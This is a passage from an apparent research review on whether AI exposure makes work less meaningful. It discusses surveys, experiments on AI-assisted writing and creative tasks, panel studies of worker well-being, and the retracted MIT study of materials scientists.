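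The formula given earlier doesn't predict these answers very well. It implies that purely transactional workers should want about 100% of their salary to quit, since they lose nothing else, but half of them would accept 80% or less. This is probably because the formula omits the value of free time. The survey also doesn't measure the lowest amount some people would accept. At least half of the status-driven workers who accepted any offer took the first one, so they might have accepted less.

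Intrinsically motivated workers want slightly more money than transactional ones. Among people who accepted an offer, the difference is about 1.9 percentage points of salary after adjusting for income, type of occupation, country and other characteristics. This understates the difference because it excludes everyone who refused 120% of their salary, and intrinsically motivated workers were more likely to refuse. Assuming the refusers would accept 120% raises the difference to 4.6 points, and using a statistical model to estimate how much more they would want raises it to 5.8. Jacobs calculates that on a US salary of $60,000 these differences come to roughly $1,100, $2,700 and $3,500 a year.

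For the editor earning 40,000, even the 5.8 points would be about 2,300, well short of the invented 8,000. But the premium is the average difference between two groups of workers. It would equal the value of meaning only if transactional workers got none from their jobs, and many probably get some. The people who refuse 120% may value their work far more than the average suggests, though the survey doesn't establish how much.

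Someone might also refuse an income fixed at today's salary because they expect raises. Jacobs doubts this is the whole explanation. Workers under 30 have the most raises ahead of them, yet they accept the lowest offers on average, and the gap between intrinsic and transactional workers is largest among those aged 55 and over.

The offers were hypothetical, so respondents could say they would never quit without having to act on their answer. They may also have doubted that any government would keep paying. Some may have planned to take the income and find another job, in which case their answer measures attachment to their current employer rather than to work in general.

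### Workers who expect AI to replace them

One of Jacobs's results could support Gans's theory. Workers who think AI is likely to replace them within ten years would accept less money to quit than other workers would, and the difference is larger for intrinsic workers than for transactional ones. In the model that estimates refusers' demands, the intrinsic premium is about 8 points among workers who feel relatively safe (one standard deviation below the average perceived threat) and about 3.4 points among those who feel threatened (one standard deviation above it). One would expect this pattern if knowing that a machine could do a job made it less meaningful.

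The same pattern could arise without any such loss. Someone who expects their job to disappear in three years gives up only three years of meaning by quitting now, so a purposeful job should command a smaller premium even if the work feels as valuable as ever. Pessimism may also make people more likely both to fear AI and to settle for less. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations, and Jacobs acknowledges that it can't establish the direction of the relation.

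### The even spread of motives

Jacobs finds only small differences between occupations in the share of workers who are intrinsically motivated. The intrinsic profile fits 38% of professionals, 34% of managers, 33% of craft workers and 31% of service and sales workers. The share hardly varies with household income either, at 32% in the lowest third, 33% in the middle and 34% in the highest. If the most meaningful occupations were generally the most exposed, one would expect many more intrinsically motivated people in office and professional jobs than in manual ones.

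Exposure to AI varies much more between occupations than the share of workers who chiefly value their work for its purpose. Most of the newer indices put professional work well above the skilled trades, and workers broadly agree. 40% of white-collar workers think AI is at least somewhat likely to replace them within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. But about 38% of professionals chiefly value their work for its purpose, compared with about 33% of craft workers. A higher risk of displacement among professionals would therefore threaten more meaningful jobs, but mainly because it would threaten more jobs of every kind.

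This is good evidence against a simple link between meaning and exposure, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one. Jacobs's profiles record what people consider important in working life, and a clerk can rate purpose as very important because the job has so little of it. They also show which motive comes first for each person, but not how strong it is. The intrinsic profile mixes the creative and social sides of meaning, which could offset each other. The occupational groups are about as broad as those in the British survey.

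The premium varies more across occupations than the motives do. It is largest among professionals, technicians and managers, and small and statistically uncertain among manual and elementary workers. This pattern fits the idea that exposed jobs carry more meaning, though Jacobs suggests better career prospects may explain part of the pattern.

The size of the non-monetary group is uncertain too. About 74% of classified workers have an intrinsic, community or status-driven profile, but nearly a third of all classified workers gave two or three motives the same top score. Jacobs assigned them to whichever of their top motives fewer workers rate that highly, so someone who gave both pay and purpose the maximum counts as intrinsic. At least 42% put a non-monetary motive above pay. Only 38% of the classified American workers are transactional, but a January 2025 poll of 1,000 US adults, Verasight's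 *Most Americans say they work mainly for the money*, gives pay a larger role.

### Purpose outside paid work

A guaranteed income would compensate people better if they could find purpose elsewhere, because Jacobs's formula uses the difference between the meaning people get in work and outside it. If the editor could replace 5,000 of the 8,000 of meaning by running a local reading scheme, fully replacing the wage would leave a loss of 3,000, before counting the value of free time.

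Jacobs asked workers how they would spend their time if they lost their job and received a basic income, and let them choose several activities. Volunteering or caring for family was chosen by 57% of intrinsic workers and 51% of community-oriented ones, compared with 46% of transactional workers. Among status-driven workers, 55% said they would look for paid work or start a business, which helps explain why they would leave their current job for so little. Leisure was the most common choice among transactional workers, at 79%.

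These are intentions, and people may overestimate how much they would volunteer. Even so, they are evidence against the assumption that lost meaning can never be replaced. They also suggest that cash alone would serve some people badly, such as a status-driven worker who wants another job when few are available.

Other surveys find that most people are wary of a life without jobs. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, who chose between two futures in which AI does most tasks. Of these, 52% chose a society with guaranteed jobs and 39% chose one with guaranteed income. Supporters of jobs often mentioned identity, purpose and companionship. Supporters of income argued that people could do meaningful things without having to work to survive. The sample came from Prolific and two thirds were under 35, so it doesn't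 represent the world's population.

A larger poll had similar results. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans about a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. They preferred a job guarantee to a universal basic income. Younger people and non-voters were more likely than others to welcome the freedom to pursue their interests, but fewer than 30% of either group did.

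These preferences don't necessarily contradict Jacobs's finding that about three quarters of workers would quit if they kept their full salary, because the questions differ. Someone who quits alone still lives in a society where friends have jobs, and can probably go back to work. In a society without jobs, no one has that choice, and people may fear that their income would depend on a government they distrust. The Collective Intelligence Project also described its guaranteed jobs as having shorter hours and better conditions. Only 27% of its respondents said their current job met their own definition of a good one, so they weren't necessarily defending work as it is now.

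Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* points to 18th-century aristocrats as an example of people who lived without paid work. They didn't look to work for meaning, and their lives at court revolved around relationships. But they grew up expecting that life, and it gave them high status. A 50-year-old editor who has built an identity around books would have to build a new one, probably without that status. Spencer (2026), in *Envisioning the Future of Work*, expects proposals for a post-work society to meet resistance and have little influence.

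Gans's assumption about meaning would also apply to unpaid activities. If editors lose purpose because a machine can edit, volunteers who write a charity's newsletter may lose it for the same reason. Looking after a parent is probably safer, because much of its value to parent and child comes from who does it.

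## Experiments on how AI changes the experience of a task

Gans assumes that people find their work less meaningful once a machine could do it. That would be hard to test on whole careers, but researchers can give people a short task, randomly vary the role of AI in it, and ask how the work felt. Random assignment ensures that differences between the groups can't be due to enthusiasts choosing to use AI, as they can in most surveys of AI users.

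### The same slogans with a different author

In the largest of these experiments, Nikolova and colleagues asked 1,511 people in the US and 2,117 in the Netherlands to help choose a slogan for a health campaign about drinking too little water. Everyone rated the same three slogans for creativity and persuasiveness. The researchers varied only the stated author, telling half the participants that a marketing professional had written the slogans and the other half that AI marketing software had.

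Participants rated how meaningful they found the task, from 1 to 7, before and after they judged the slogans. At the end they could suggest a slogan of their own. Because this was optional, Nikolova and colleagues used the suggestions as a measure of effort. The table gives the effect of the AI label on each outcome, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | US | Netherlands | Both countries |
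|---|---|---|---|
| Change in task meaning (1–7 scale) | −0.10 (0.09) | −0.07 (0.06) | −0.09 (0.04) |
| Share suggesting a slogan, in percentage points | −0.5 (2.8) | −4.4 (1.9) | −3.4 (1.4) |
| Trust in the author to write a creative slogan (1–5 scale) | −0.48 (0.08) | −0.31 (0.04) | −0.38 (0.03) |
| Rating of the slogans' creativity (1–5 scale) | −0.06 (0.06) | −0.11 (0.04) | −0.09 (0.03) |

The combined fall in meaning is about 0.07 standard deviations, equivalent to one person in twelve lowering their rating by a point. Neither country's estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, and the combined estimate only barely is. When Nikolova and colleagues also compared the final ratings, adjusting for the initial ones, the effect was 0.05 standard deviations and narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. Judging the slogans seems to have disappointed participants more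 than the label did, since Dutch participants who thought a person had written the slogans still lowered their rating of the task by 0.47 points.

The effect on effort is larger. About 26% of participants suggested a slogan, so a fall of 3.4 percentage points means 13% fewer suggestions. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, the researchers' own summary, mistakenly calls this a 13% increase. The fall is mainly among Dutch participants, but the difference between the countries could easily be chance.

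An earlier experiment found the opposite. Abel and Johnson (2025), as described by Nikolova and colleagues, gave 654 Americans the same short story and told some that ChatGPT had written it and others that a person had. In a one-minute typing task afterwards, people told that ChatGPT was the author typed about 19% more words. But only those who had agreed to work in exchange for the story's ending did the typing, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

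Participants evidently noticed the label, since it affected their trust in the slogans' author about five times as much, in standard deviations, as it affected how meaningful they found the task. They also thought slightly less of the slogans, which gave them more reason to offer a better one, yet fewer did. Perhaps they saw little point in contributing once a machine had done the creative part. Nikolova and colleagues say their design can't distinguish this from other explanations, such as worry about being replaced.

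Only about half the participants had jobs. The estimated fall in meaning was 0.03 points among them and 0.15 among the rest. This difference could also be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think the effect is stronger among workers. Someone who writes slogans for a living might still react quite differently from someone judging slogans for a survey.

### Pasting AI's answers and working with it

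Participants in the slogan experiment never used AI, but some did in a study by Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin and two colleagues, which Tkacik (2026) describes in *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*. The researchers recruited about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management, and gave them writing tasks similar to their daily work. One group wrote unaided, another used AI to work on their own ideas, and a third copied and pasted AI's answers.

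People who pasted felt nearly 20% less ownership of the result than people who wrote unaided. They also rated the work as nearly 10% less meaningful and were nearly 10% less confident that they could do it without AI. People who worked on their own ideas with AI gave ratings similar to those of people who wrote unaided. These percentages compare average ratings, so 10% lower might mean 4.5 rather than 5.0 on a seven-point scale. The fall in the slogan experiment, calculated the same way, is only about 2%.

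People who pasted still enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the result, by up to 29%. Because satisfaction rose while meaning fell, an average of the two, like O'Neill and colleagues' occupational scores, could stay the same or even increase as people saw less purpose in their work.

The finding that collaborative use does no harm is less certain than the one about pasting. With about 90 people per group, an experiment is likely to detect only differences of around 0.4 standard deviations or more. Detecting an effect as small as the slogan experiment's would take roughly 3,200 people per group. Collaborative use may therefore reduce meaning by an amount too small for the study to detect.

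It is also unclear how much of the effect of pasting is due to AI. Copying a colleague's answers would probably feel fairly meaningless too, but none of the three groups did that. Lee and colleagues told people to paste, whereas people at work may choose to do so mostly for tasks they already consider pointless, in which case they have less meaning to lose.

*Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-assisted with manual work among 408 participants and found that using AI reduced meaning and ownership, though less among people who were satisfied with their jobs. This is some evidence that AI's presence matters in itself, but the comparison doesn't separate people who let AI do the task from people who worked on it with AI.

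### Returning to work without AI

Lee and colleagues then had everyone complete another writing task unaided. Those who had pasted AI's answers still reported less meaning and less confidence, and they no longer reported the enjoyment they had earlier. They were 21% less satisfied with what they wrote than people who had worked unaided from the start. This drop was smaller for people who had earlier collaborated with AI.

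Tkacik's article suggests that going back to manual work can't easily undo the damage. But the whole experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, so it shows only that the effect lasts through one more task. Some of the dissatisfaction may come from comparison, since someone who has just handed in a polished AI text is likely to notice the faults in their own writing.

Yukun Liu, Suqing Wu and three colleagues found a similar pattern in four earlier experiments, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, with a much larger sample of more than 3,500 people. Participants wrote social media posts, emails and performance reviews or came up with ideas. According to *Research*, the American Association for Physician Leadership's reprint of the researchers' summary, AI improved the work. Performance reviews written with it were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone. But when people who had used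 AI moved on to a different task without it, their intrinsic motivation was 11% lower on average and their boredom 20% higher. People who had worked without AI throughout changed little.

According to the headline of Braun's *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (2025), AI makes employees bored with their jobs, but the participants rated a short task, not their jobs. Liu, Wu and colleagues think AI removes the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the interesting ones. That may be true of the task people did with AI, but it doesn't obviously explain why they then found a different task dull, since they did all of that one themselves. A simpler explanation is that ordinary effort feels more tedious after an easy task.

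Liu, Wu and colleagues also asked people how much they felt in control of their work. People felt less in control when they used AI and regained that feeling when they stopped, but their motivation did not recover with it. Restoring autonomy, which most theories consider one of the main sources of meaning, did not immediately restore people's interest.

Before Lee and colleagues, Noy and Zhang also found a rise in satisfaction. In their 2023 experiment, they gave 444 professionals realistic writing tasks and let some of them use ChatGPT. According to Nikolova and colleagues, those with access worked faster, wrote better, and reported higher job satisfaction and more confidence in their abilities, but the effect on satisfaction had disappeared two weeks later. ChatGPT was only a few months old, so the pleasure may have been partly novelty. The result suggests that a rating taken just after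 a task is a poor guide to how people will feel two weeks later. It is weaker evidence that AI makes work more satisfying, although it is sometimes cited for that claim.

### Who has the ideas

"Using AI" can mean having it check a finished draft or having it invent the whole thing. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, tested where in the process people's involvement matters. They had 285 students at the University of Georgia write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on the next. For the second story, they assigned each student at random to one of three ways of working:

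- In "Human Confirmation", AI produced the idea, outline, draft and edits, and the student could only approve or reject them.
- In "Human Creativity", the student produced the idea and outline, and AI did the drafting and editing.
- In "Copilot", the student and AI worked together at every stage.

On the second day, students limited to approving AI's work were less satisfied than the others. Their average rating of the process's flexibility fell from 5.10 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale, with no similar fall in the other groups. In essays written afterwards, they also expressed less pride in their stories. One student reported feeling "super removed from the content of the story".

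These results are only suggestive. When Hosanagar and Ahn compared how much each student's ratings had changed between the two days, the differences between groups were in the same direction but could have been due to chance. The difference in pride falls just short of statistical significance after correcting for the ten themes they examined in the essays. Students who could only approve the AI's work had a weaker sense of partnership with it, and that difference remains significant after the correction.

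The three groups took about equally long, so leaving the creative part to the students didn't measurably slow the work. Relative to their stories from the day before, the group that only approved AI's work wrote worse stories than the Copilot group. If this holds in workplaces, an employer would have little reason to give the creative part of its writers' work to AI. But the AI was a 2022 model, and its weak plots may explain much of the difference in quality. A current model might write better stories without the student's help, and the employer would then have to choose between quality and the writer's satisfaction.

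Students who came up with the story were content to let AI write the sentences, although one complained that the result "just didn't have my voice". Professional writers might feel differently, because many novelists see the sentences as the creative part and the plot as a structure for them. The experiment therefore supports keeping people involved in whatever they regard as creative, but it doesn't establish that the creative part is always coming up with the idea.

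Hosanagar and Ahn also forbade the students in Human Confirmation from offering ideas at any stage. These students lost both the creative part of the task and the freedom to decide how to work, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two losses. A writer who could step in at any time but usually chose not to might mind much less.

Zhang and Amos (2026) studied the same division of labour in visual art. According to Nikolova and colleagues, Zhang and Amos first interviewed digital artists, then asked Americans to imagine one of three jobs, in which a person did all the creative work, wrote prompts for AI to make the images, or corrected what AI had made. Across three experiments with 157, 166 and 379 participants, people judged both jobs involving AI less meaningful than the one without it. They thought these jobs offered less autonomy and less chance to use skills. The effect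 was strongest among people who value work for its own sake.

This matters for the most meaningful occupations, which presumably attract many such people. But the participants only imagined the work, so their answers may mostly reflect what they think an artist should do. Someone who has never retouched an image may not know how absorbing or tiresome it can be. Nikolova and colleagues also suggest that the studies of imagined reactions found larger effects than their own experiment, which measured real ones, though the measures aren't directly comparable.

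*Between the Spark and the System* (2026) reports an experiment in which 400 people did creative work with an AI system that either assisted them or automated the work. People whose system assisted them felt more ownership of the result, which in turn led them to identify more strongly as creative people.

### AI as a colleague

AI can also change whom people work with. Nikolova and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Sadeghian and Hassenzahl asked 104 people to imagine organizing a large company meeting with either a human colleague or an AI system. Some participants imagined preparing the content, and others imagined handling the routine arrangements. In both roles, participants expected working with AI to be less motivating and less meaningful than working with a person.

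In this experiment, the presence of AI did matter, even for people who kept the creative role. But people without AI worked with a colleague, whereas in the writing experiments they worked alone. Replacing a colleague with AI removes companionship, a social source of meaning. A job could therefore lose meaning even if AI took over only tasks the worker never did.

In a later online experiment, Sadeghian and colleagues (2024) compared supervising AI, receiving advice from it, and working with it directly. People found the job most meaningful when they worked directly with AI as a teammate, took part in decisions and remained accountable for them. *The New Social Image* (2026), which reviews this research, adds that AI in the role of a superior makes work less meaningful.

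Participants preferred working alongside AI to supervising it, even though employers often present supervision as the safe and dignified role for people once AI does the work. But compared with the other arrangements, being a teammate gives people more to do, more say in decisions and something resembling company, and the experiment doesn't show which of these they liked.

### The study of materials scientists that MIT disowned

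In November 2024, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which appeared to show the same loss of creative work among scientists in a real company. It described more than 1,000 scientists at the research laboratory of a large American firm. The firm had supposedly given an AI tool for designing new materials to randomly chosen teams, a few at a time.

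The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. AI had taken over more than half the work of generating ideas, and the scientists spent much of their time judging its suggestions. Discussions of meaningful work most often cited the paper's figure that 82% of the scientists were less satisfied, because their work had become less creative and made less use of their skills.

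The well-known MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised the paper, newspapers covered it, and the student submitted it to a leading journal. Early in 2025, a computer scientist who knew materials research raised doubts about it with Acemoglu and Autor, who took them to the university. After a confidential review, MIT announced in May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the journal and the public archive that hosted it.

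This problem is much more serious than the small samples and imagined jobs in the other studies. An experiment with 104 participants gives an imprecise estimate, but the estimate is based on real people's answers. If nobody can vouch for where a paper's data came from, the 82% may not describe any scientists at all, so it should get no weight in an average. MIT cited student privacy law and did not publish the details of its review, so readers can't tell which parts of the paper, if any, might be sound.

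The 82% figure's close agreement with the experiments on creative work is not a good reason to keep it. Most people would expect scientists to dislike checking a machine's ideas all day, so someone making up a result could easily have guessed it. That plausibility probably helped the paper spread. Articles from before May 2025 still contain the figure, and anything that relies on them for AI's effect on scientists' satisfaction needs checking.

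### Creative control, and what short tasks leave out

In the experiments where people did or imagined creative work, the losses were clearest when AI generated the ideas and the person pasted, corrected or approved them, and small or undetectable when people developed their own ideas with AI's help. Who does the creative part, and who decides what happens to it, seems to matter more than whether AI is used. The main exception is the loss of a human colleague.

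Exposure scores don't distinguish between AI that helps with a task and AI that takes it over. Judging by these experiments, a designer who sketches concepts and has AI develop them would probably lose little of the work's meaning, but one who tidies up AI's concepts could lose a good deal. We therefore need to know how employers will divide the work before we can expect a highly exposed, meaningful occupation to lose its meaning.

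Hosanagar and Ahn used ChatGPT 3.5, but they expect the differences in satisfaction to persist with newer models because they think people will want agency and ownership however good AI becomes. That may well be true, but people could find both harder to get. A student who improves a weak plot by ChatGPT 3.5 has made a real difference to the story. If AI's plots were plainly better, someone who insisted on using their own at work might start to feel that they were doing it for their own enjoyment and that their employer was only tolerating it.

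The experiments are also too short to show how people adjust to AI over time. The students in Georgia used AI for a single session of at most 105 minutes. Over several years, a designer might come to take pride in directing AI, as film directors do in films they didn't shoot. Another might lose the skill to work without it, or be expected to produce three times as many designs. A third might leave the profession.

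## Surveys and panel studies of well-being in exposed occupations

The writing experiments lasted minutes or hours. In a panel study, the same people answer questions about their jobs and health year after year, so the results can show whether jobs in exposed occupations have become worse. The most relevant panel study found little change, but its data end before ChatGPT's release. Newer surveys cover generative AI, but in many of them each person responds only once.

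### Two decades of German workers

Giuntella, Konig and Stella (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, used data from 2000 to 2020 from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. They scored workers' occupations for exposure to AI, then compared how well-being changed among exposed and less exposed workers. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate:

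effect of AI = change among exposed workers − change among less exposed workers

Suppose job satisfaction falls from 7.2 to 7.0 out of 10 among exposed workers, and from 6.8 to 6.7 among the others. The estimated effect is −0.2 − (−0.1) = −0.1. Exposed workers are more satisfied in both periods, perhaps because they earn more, but that gap drops out of the calculation. This is a big advantage over comparing satisfaction and exposure at a single point in time.

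The method works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without AI. Giuntella, Konig and Stella checked this with an event study, which repeats the comparison for each year. Before AI became widely available, well-being and health had followed similar trends in both groups.

They found no sizeable harm to well-being or mental health afterwards. According to Nikolova and colleagues' summary of the results, exposure was generally unrelated to job or life satisfaction. Exposed workers' health may have improved, possibly because their jobs became less physically demanding. But people who worked directly with AI reported slightly lower well-being.

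These results are compatible, because an occupation's exposure score applies to everyone in it, including people who never use AI. If one in ten people in exposed occupations worked with AI and each lost 0.3 points of satisfaction, the average would fall by 0.03 points, which is hard to tell from zero. The people who work with AI may also differ from their colleagues in other ways, so AI may not have caused their lower well-being.

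In an earlier version of the study, *Artificial Intelligence and Workers’ Well-Being* (2023), the same three economists found that exposed workers had become less satisfied with their jobs and lives since 2015 and more worried about job security, though their mental health had not suffered. Both versions cover the same two decades, so they presumably reached different conclusions because the researchers changed how they measured exposure or compared workers. A result that depends on such choices doesn't firmly establish whether AI had harmed satisfaction by 2020.

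The 2023 version assigned exposure by the first occupation each person had worked in. This stops people from changing groups when they leave a job because of AI, but it also misclassifies anyone who moved for other reasons. Suppose a quarter of the people who started in exposed occupations now work in unexposed ones, and a quarter of those who started in unexposed occupations now work in exposed ones. Then 75% of the "exposed" group and 25% of the "unexposed" group are actually exposed, and the measured effect is half the true one.

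The Debrief's *The Worst-Case Scenarios Are Not Inevitable* notes that the study excludes workers who entered the labour market after 2010. The study therefore misses the youngest adults, who have most of their careers ahead of them. One of the researchers cautioned that it may be too early to see AI's full effects.

The study's main outcomes also don't include meaning. In the experiment where people pasted AI's answers, satisfaction rose while meaning fell, so stable job satisfaction doesn't rule out a loss of meaning. A study of robots gives some idea of how large such a loss might be. SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) describes research by Milena Nikolova, Femke Cnossen and Boris Nikolaev on 20 European countries, where the use of industrial robots rose by an average of 389% between 2005 and 2020. The researchers associated this increase with a 3.5% loss of meaningfulness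 for the average worker. Workers also reported less autonomy. A loss of that size, spread over 15 years, would be easy to miss in a short study.

### What users of AI report

Bryson and colleagues (2026) studied how intensively individual workers in Finland use AI. Nikolova and colleagues report that the study found no relation between intensity of use and job satisfaction, but that heavier users were slightly more engaged in their work. Engagement usually refers to how energetic and absorbed people feel, which is closer to intrinsic motivation than satisfaction is. It is uncertain whether using AI increases engagement, because enthusiastic workers may also be the first to try new tools.

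In a 2026 American survey, people who used AI for more kinds of work task reported slightly higher life satisfaction. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* counts how many of 11 kinds of task each person used AI for. About 48% of employed adults used it for none. An increase of one standard deviation in the count, or roughly three tasks, was associated with life satisfaction 0.10 standard deviations higher. Adjusting for education, income and similar characteristics lowered the figure to 0.08, and adjusting also for occupation type and remote work raised it to 0.11. The association therefore doesn't arise only because AI users have more pleasant kinds of job. They could still be healthier, more confident or better managed than other people in the same occupation.

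Asking people more than once helps a little with this problem. *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout* uses a cross-lagged panel model, which estimates influence in both directions:

later burnout = a × earlier AI use + b × earlier burnout

later AI use = c × earlier burnout + d × earlier AI use

The researchers found a small positive *a*, meaning that people who used AI more at first were later slightly more burned out than others who had started out equally burned out. Heavier use also predicted lower intrinsic motivation later, and people with lower motivation were more burned out. In the main model *c* was positive too, which may mean that exhausted people turned to AI for relief, but this result disappeared when the researchers changed the model.

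The fall in motivation resembles what the short experiments found when people returned to working without AI, but it is harder to reconcile with the higher engagement in Finland. Perhaps workers who were already absorbed in their jobs use AI more, and their motivation then declines somewhat. A survey taken at one time would show only that absorbed workers use AI more. Even the longitudinal study can't rule out a third cause, such as a deadline that makes people use more AI one month and leaves them exhausted the next.

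Some surveys of AI at work measure exposure to technologies other than generative AI. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* covers more than 8,000 employees in 27 European countries and finds that exposure to AI at work is associated with slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security. But its measure of exposure includes software that allocates work and tracks employees automatically. The association may therefore partly reflect, for example, the unhappiness of warehouse workers whose scanners time every trip, which isn't evidence of how designers feel about generated images.

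### Fear of replacement and overwork

In a study published in *Frontiers in Public Health* on 24 November 2026, researchers surveyed 337 information and communication technology (ICT) employees in China about the threat of replacement itself, which is closer to Gans's theory. Kommersant's *Трудоголизм связали с угрозой автоматизации* (2026) reports that the employees first rated how much they worried about technology replacing staff, how meaningful their work was, and how prone they were to overwork. A month later they answered questions about burnout.

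People who worried more about being replaced tended to overwork more, and the relation was stronger among those who found their work meaningful. People prone to overwork then reported more signs of burnout. The researchers call this pattern defensive workaholism, meaning that people overwork to protect their position.

As a made-up example, suppose each extra point of worry goes with 0.2 more points of overwork for someone who finds their work fairly meaningless, and 0.4 more for someone who finds it very meaningful. If each point of overwork goes with half a point of burnout, two extra points of worry go with 0.2 more points of burnout for the first person and 0.4 more for the second.

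| | Burnout with little worry | Added by two points of worry | Burnout with more worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work feels meaningless | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Work feels meaningful | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The person with meaningful work is more sensitive to the threat but less burned out in both cases. So the survey's result doesn't imply that people with meaningful jobs are the most burned out or would be better off caring less.

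SmarterArticles overstates the evidence by saying that the threat of displacement "drives" burnout. The researchers measured burnout only in the second wave, so they can't show that anyone's burnout changed. They asked about worry and overwork at the same time, so long hours may have made people worry more. All 337 people worked in one industry in one country, where long hours could have causes other than worry about displacement.

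The threat of replacement may make work feel less meaningful, as well as hurting workers more when they find their work meaningful. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* argues that people get some of their meaning from belonging to an occupation, and that the prospect of replacement undermines their sense that the occupation is special. If this is right, some of the workers most hurt by the threat would already have given low ratings for meaning in the ICT survey's first wave, and the survey would group them with people who had never cared much about their work.

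The predicted behaviour differs as well. The ICT workers who feared replacement worked more, whereas people in the slogan experiment contributed less when they thought AI had written the slogans. Unlike the experiment's participants, the ICT workers had jobs to protect, which gave them a reason to work harder even if the work now felt less worthwhile.

Reviews of the wider literature also link fear of AI to strain. *Impact of artificial intelligence and work digitalization on mental health* identifies perceived threat as a main way that AI leads to stress, often through job insecurity and workload. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* finds several others. For instance, people who feel strained by the technology are more exhausted, and people confident in using it are less so. But most of the studies are observational, and the European survey of 8,000 employees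 did not support the idea that AI exposure harms well-being by making people feel threatened.

Exposure scores are a poor substitute for asking workers whether they fear displacement. Gallup finds that workers with similar exposure can differ in this fear, and that those who feel respected at work or believe their employer cares about their well-being are about six or seven percentage points less likely to report it. Poor management could therefore make an occupation's exposure look more harmful than it is.

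### Writers who see AI as a rival

Writing is one of the clearest cases of valued work that AI can do. In *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) surveyed 403 people who write for a living. They scored how far each person saw AI as a collaborator separately from how far they saw it as a rival, since a writer can see it as both.

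They also asked about job crafting, the changes workers make to fit a job to their own values. A writer might rearrange tasks, seek out different colleagues or think differently about the role. They also measured skill maintenance, which means continuing to practise a skill after mastering it.

Writers who mainly saw AI as a rival did more to keep up their skills, but they were less satisfied and under more strain. Writers who mainly saw it as a collaborator felt more productive and more satisfied, but they practised their skills less, which Varanasi and colleagues associate with long-term skill deterioration. The researchers didn't test anyone's writing, though, and they say people may not notice their own skills declining.

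To study the two attitudes together, they used response surface analysis. It fits a curved surface of this general form, where R is rivalry and C is collaboration:

outcome = b₀ + b₁R + b₂C + b₃R² + b₄RC + b₅C²

The squared terms allow an attitude to matter more or less as it gets stronger. The RC term allows the effect of rivalry to depend on how collaborative the writer feels. Writers high in both rivalry and collaboration reported a lot of job crafting and skill maintenance, and high productivity, but they were less satisfied than writers who felt collaborative without much rivalry.

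Varanasi and colleagues recommend designing AI tools with more friction, to encourage some rivalry. Their data don't really justify this, because they surveyed each writer only once. Dedicated writers may both practise more and resent AI more, in which case added friction would irritate them without making them practise more. The recommendation could also reduce writers' satisfaction in exchange for skills that their employers may not reward.

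The split among writers matters more to the question of meaningful work than the recommendation does. People doing similar work in the same exposed occupation can have quite different experiences of AI. Those who care most about keeping their craft may also be the unhappiest with AI, though the survey doesn't measure how much they cared before AI arrived.

### Interviews and first-hand accounts

Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, interviewed 24 people between January and April 2024. Eight worked in information technology, eight worked in restaurants and bars, and eight were doctors. The interviewers asked separately about meaningfulness and about job decency, which covers basic conditions such as hours, pay and security. Each person then imagined working with an AI of their choice.

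The technology workers and doctors expected better hours but a worse social image, because outsiders might wrongly think that AI did most of their job. The service workers expected no improvement in hours, but thought that working with AI would raise their standing. Workers in the more prestigious jobs thus expected to lose some prestige, regardless of what AI actually did in their work. All eight technology workers already used AI daily, while most of the others had little experience with it. Because the interviews covered so few people and relied on what they imagined about the future, the results can suggest how AI might affect different jobs but not how often it does.

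Some professionals describe a loss that closely fits Gans's theory. *“精神离职”的职场人该如何找寻工作的意义* (2026), by *China Youth Daily* reporter Sun Qingling, covers an October 2026 conference on mental health at work. Zhang Xichao, a psychology professor at Beijing Normal University, told the conference that, while preparing the talk, Zhang could not surpass some of AI's new concepts and reasoning with any amount of effort. Zhang found this a blow, and asked where a person's value lies if they feel inferior to AI.

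Jennifer Jordan, who teaches executives, gives a similar account in The Straits Times' *Why AI’s gains could come with a burnout cost* (2026). One executive told the class, "Sometimes, I wonder why I bother going to work at all." According to Jordan, the executive wasn't burned out in the usual sense but no longer knew where a person fitted in. But machines had already taken over some of the executive's tasks, so the account doesn't isolate the effect of merely knowing that a machine could do the job. Zhang's account comes closer, since Zhang still wrote and gave the talk.

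Neither account shows how common the feeling is. People tell such stories because they are striking, and a professor who felt unaffected would have had less reason to speak at a conference on mental health. Jiang Tao, a researcher at a workplace counselling company, told Sun that people who adapt well to AI gain confidence but carry a greater mental load, while those who adapt more slowly become more anxious and less confident. Jiang's observations draw on many cases, but people who contact a counselling service aren't typical workers.

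### Do dull tasks give people a rest?

Some psychologists object to the usual advice to give AI the dull tasks and leave people the interesting ones, because dull tasks also provide rest. In *AI promises to free workers from grunt work* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the psychotherapist Amy Morin argues that people have limited attention and tire much faster if they do demanding work all day. Sorting an inbox also gives them a sense of having finished something, and time away from a hard problem can help them see it differently.

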